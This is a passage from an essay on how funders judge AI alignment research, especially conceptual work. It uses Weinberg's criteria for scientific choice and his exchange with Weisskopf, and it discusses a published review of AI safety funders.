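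In the second part of his essay, he noticed another danger, which is relevant to renewals. Government agencies had started research to serve a definite mission, but ten years later people were pursuing some of it for its own sake while still calling it applied. Specialists are unlikely to report this change, since the work may be as good as ever. A funder that judged relevance only at the first grant would miss it.

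### Who can judge conceptual work

Some critics in alignment think the main failure is in judging conceptual work, which tries to clarify the problem itself, for instance by asking what it means for a machine to have a goal, often before there is anything to measure or prove. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* complains that Open Philanthropy relied too much on easily read signs of quality and gave much of its money to interpretability, tests of models and academics. Its author urges the organisation to hire "the very rare people who can evaluate conceptual research on technical merit" instead of going by credentials. The review also asks AISI to add agent foundations to its research priorities, though the author had seen few of AISI's grants and thought it might be one of the best funders. The author had kept a list of funders for several years, and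 discloses that projects they had helped received money from some of the funders reviewed.

A program officer can check the postdocs' probe against examples and see how often it is right. A new concept has no such test, and its value may become clear only when a very capable system behaves well or badly, which the *Opinionated Review* calls too late. Even an officer with no prejudice against theory could therefore end up with a lopsided portfolio. If 50 good proposals of each kind arrive, and the officer recognises 60% of the good experiments but only 20% of the good concepts, the officer will fund 30 experimental projects and 10 conceptual ones. Anyone who then surveys the portfolio will see three times as much good experimental work as conceptual work, and may conclude that experiments are more promising.

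Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI shows that a funder can get theoretical work judged on its merits if it spends enough time. Coefficient Giving has made large grants to Resolution and to Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians, so it does not avoid theory. But those grants only partly answer the complaint, because a grant officer can fund a whole organisation without being able to judge a new concept.

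Weinberg's argument suggests, by contrast, that people who understand conceptual work could help a funder judge whether it was competent, but would be poor judges of whether it deserved more money than the probe. Anyone who has spent years on agent foundations is likely to think it important. The *Opinionated Review* illustrates this difficulty in suggesting new regrantors to Manifund. It leaves out people who care only about their own agenda, which is a sensible precaution, but also selects people expected to fund projects that its author finds hopeful. A donor who did not already share that outlook would have no reason to think those people were better judges than the present regrantors. To judge relevance, Weinberg would want someone who sees many fields and belongs to none of those competing for the money, which is roughly a program officer's position.

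The specialists' best reply comes from Victor Weisskopf, who was running CERN, the European laboratory for high-energy physics, when Weinberg gave that field low marks. In Weisskopf and Weinberg, *Two Open Letters* (1964), Weisskopf accepts all three external criteria but says that Weinberg applied them superficially. He argues that protons and neutrons are the basis of all matter, so research into their structure could hardly be remote from the rest of science. He adds that most physicists could also work without relativity, yet relativity was worth more than high-energy physics was costing. A defender of conceptual alignment research can similarly argue that every method for controlling AI systems depends on some idea of what a goal is, even if the people who build probes never think about it. An outsider with a broad view sees which fields cite one another today but may miss the field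 they all depend on.

Weinberg replied that relativity had been cheap, and that quantum mechanics made a better comparison. In 1926 the lack of a theory of the atom was holding up progress throughout physical science. He saw few fields, apart perhaps from cosmology, that were "waiting breathlessly for insights from high-energy physics". His test requires the judge only to find out who is stuck without the specialist's work, not to understand it. He admitted in his essay that the test can fail. No chemist was waiting for nuclear magnetic resonance, and the physicists who discovered it could not have guessed that chemists would use it to work out the structure of molecules.

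A funder could still try the test on conceptual alignment research. It could separately ask twenty researchers who do experiments what they would most need clarified before trusting a method such as the postdocs' probe on a much more capable model. If twelve of them named the same confusion about what it means for a model to have information, a philosopher or theorist who proposed to work on it would have evidence that the work was relevant, from people with no stake in the proposal. The specialists would then have to judge whether the attempt was any good. If all twenty named different things, or nothing, the funder would have some reason to keep its conceptual grants small, though the example of nuclear magnetic resonance is a reason not to stop them.
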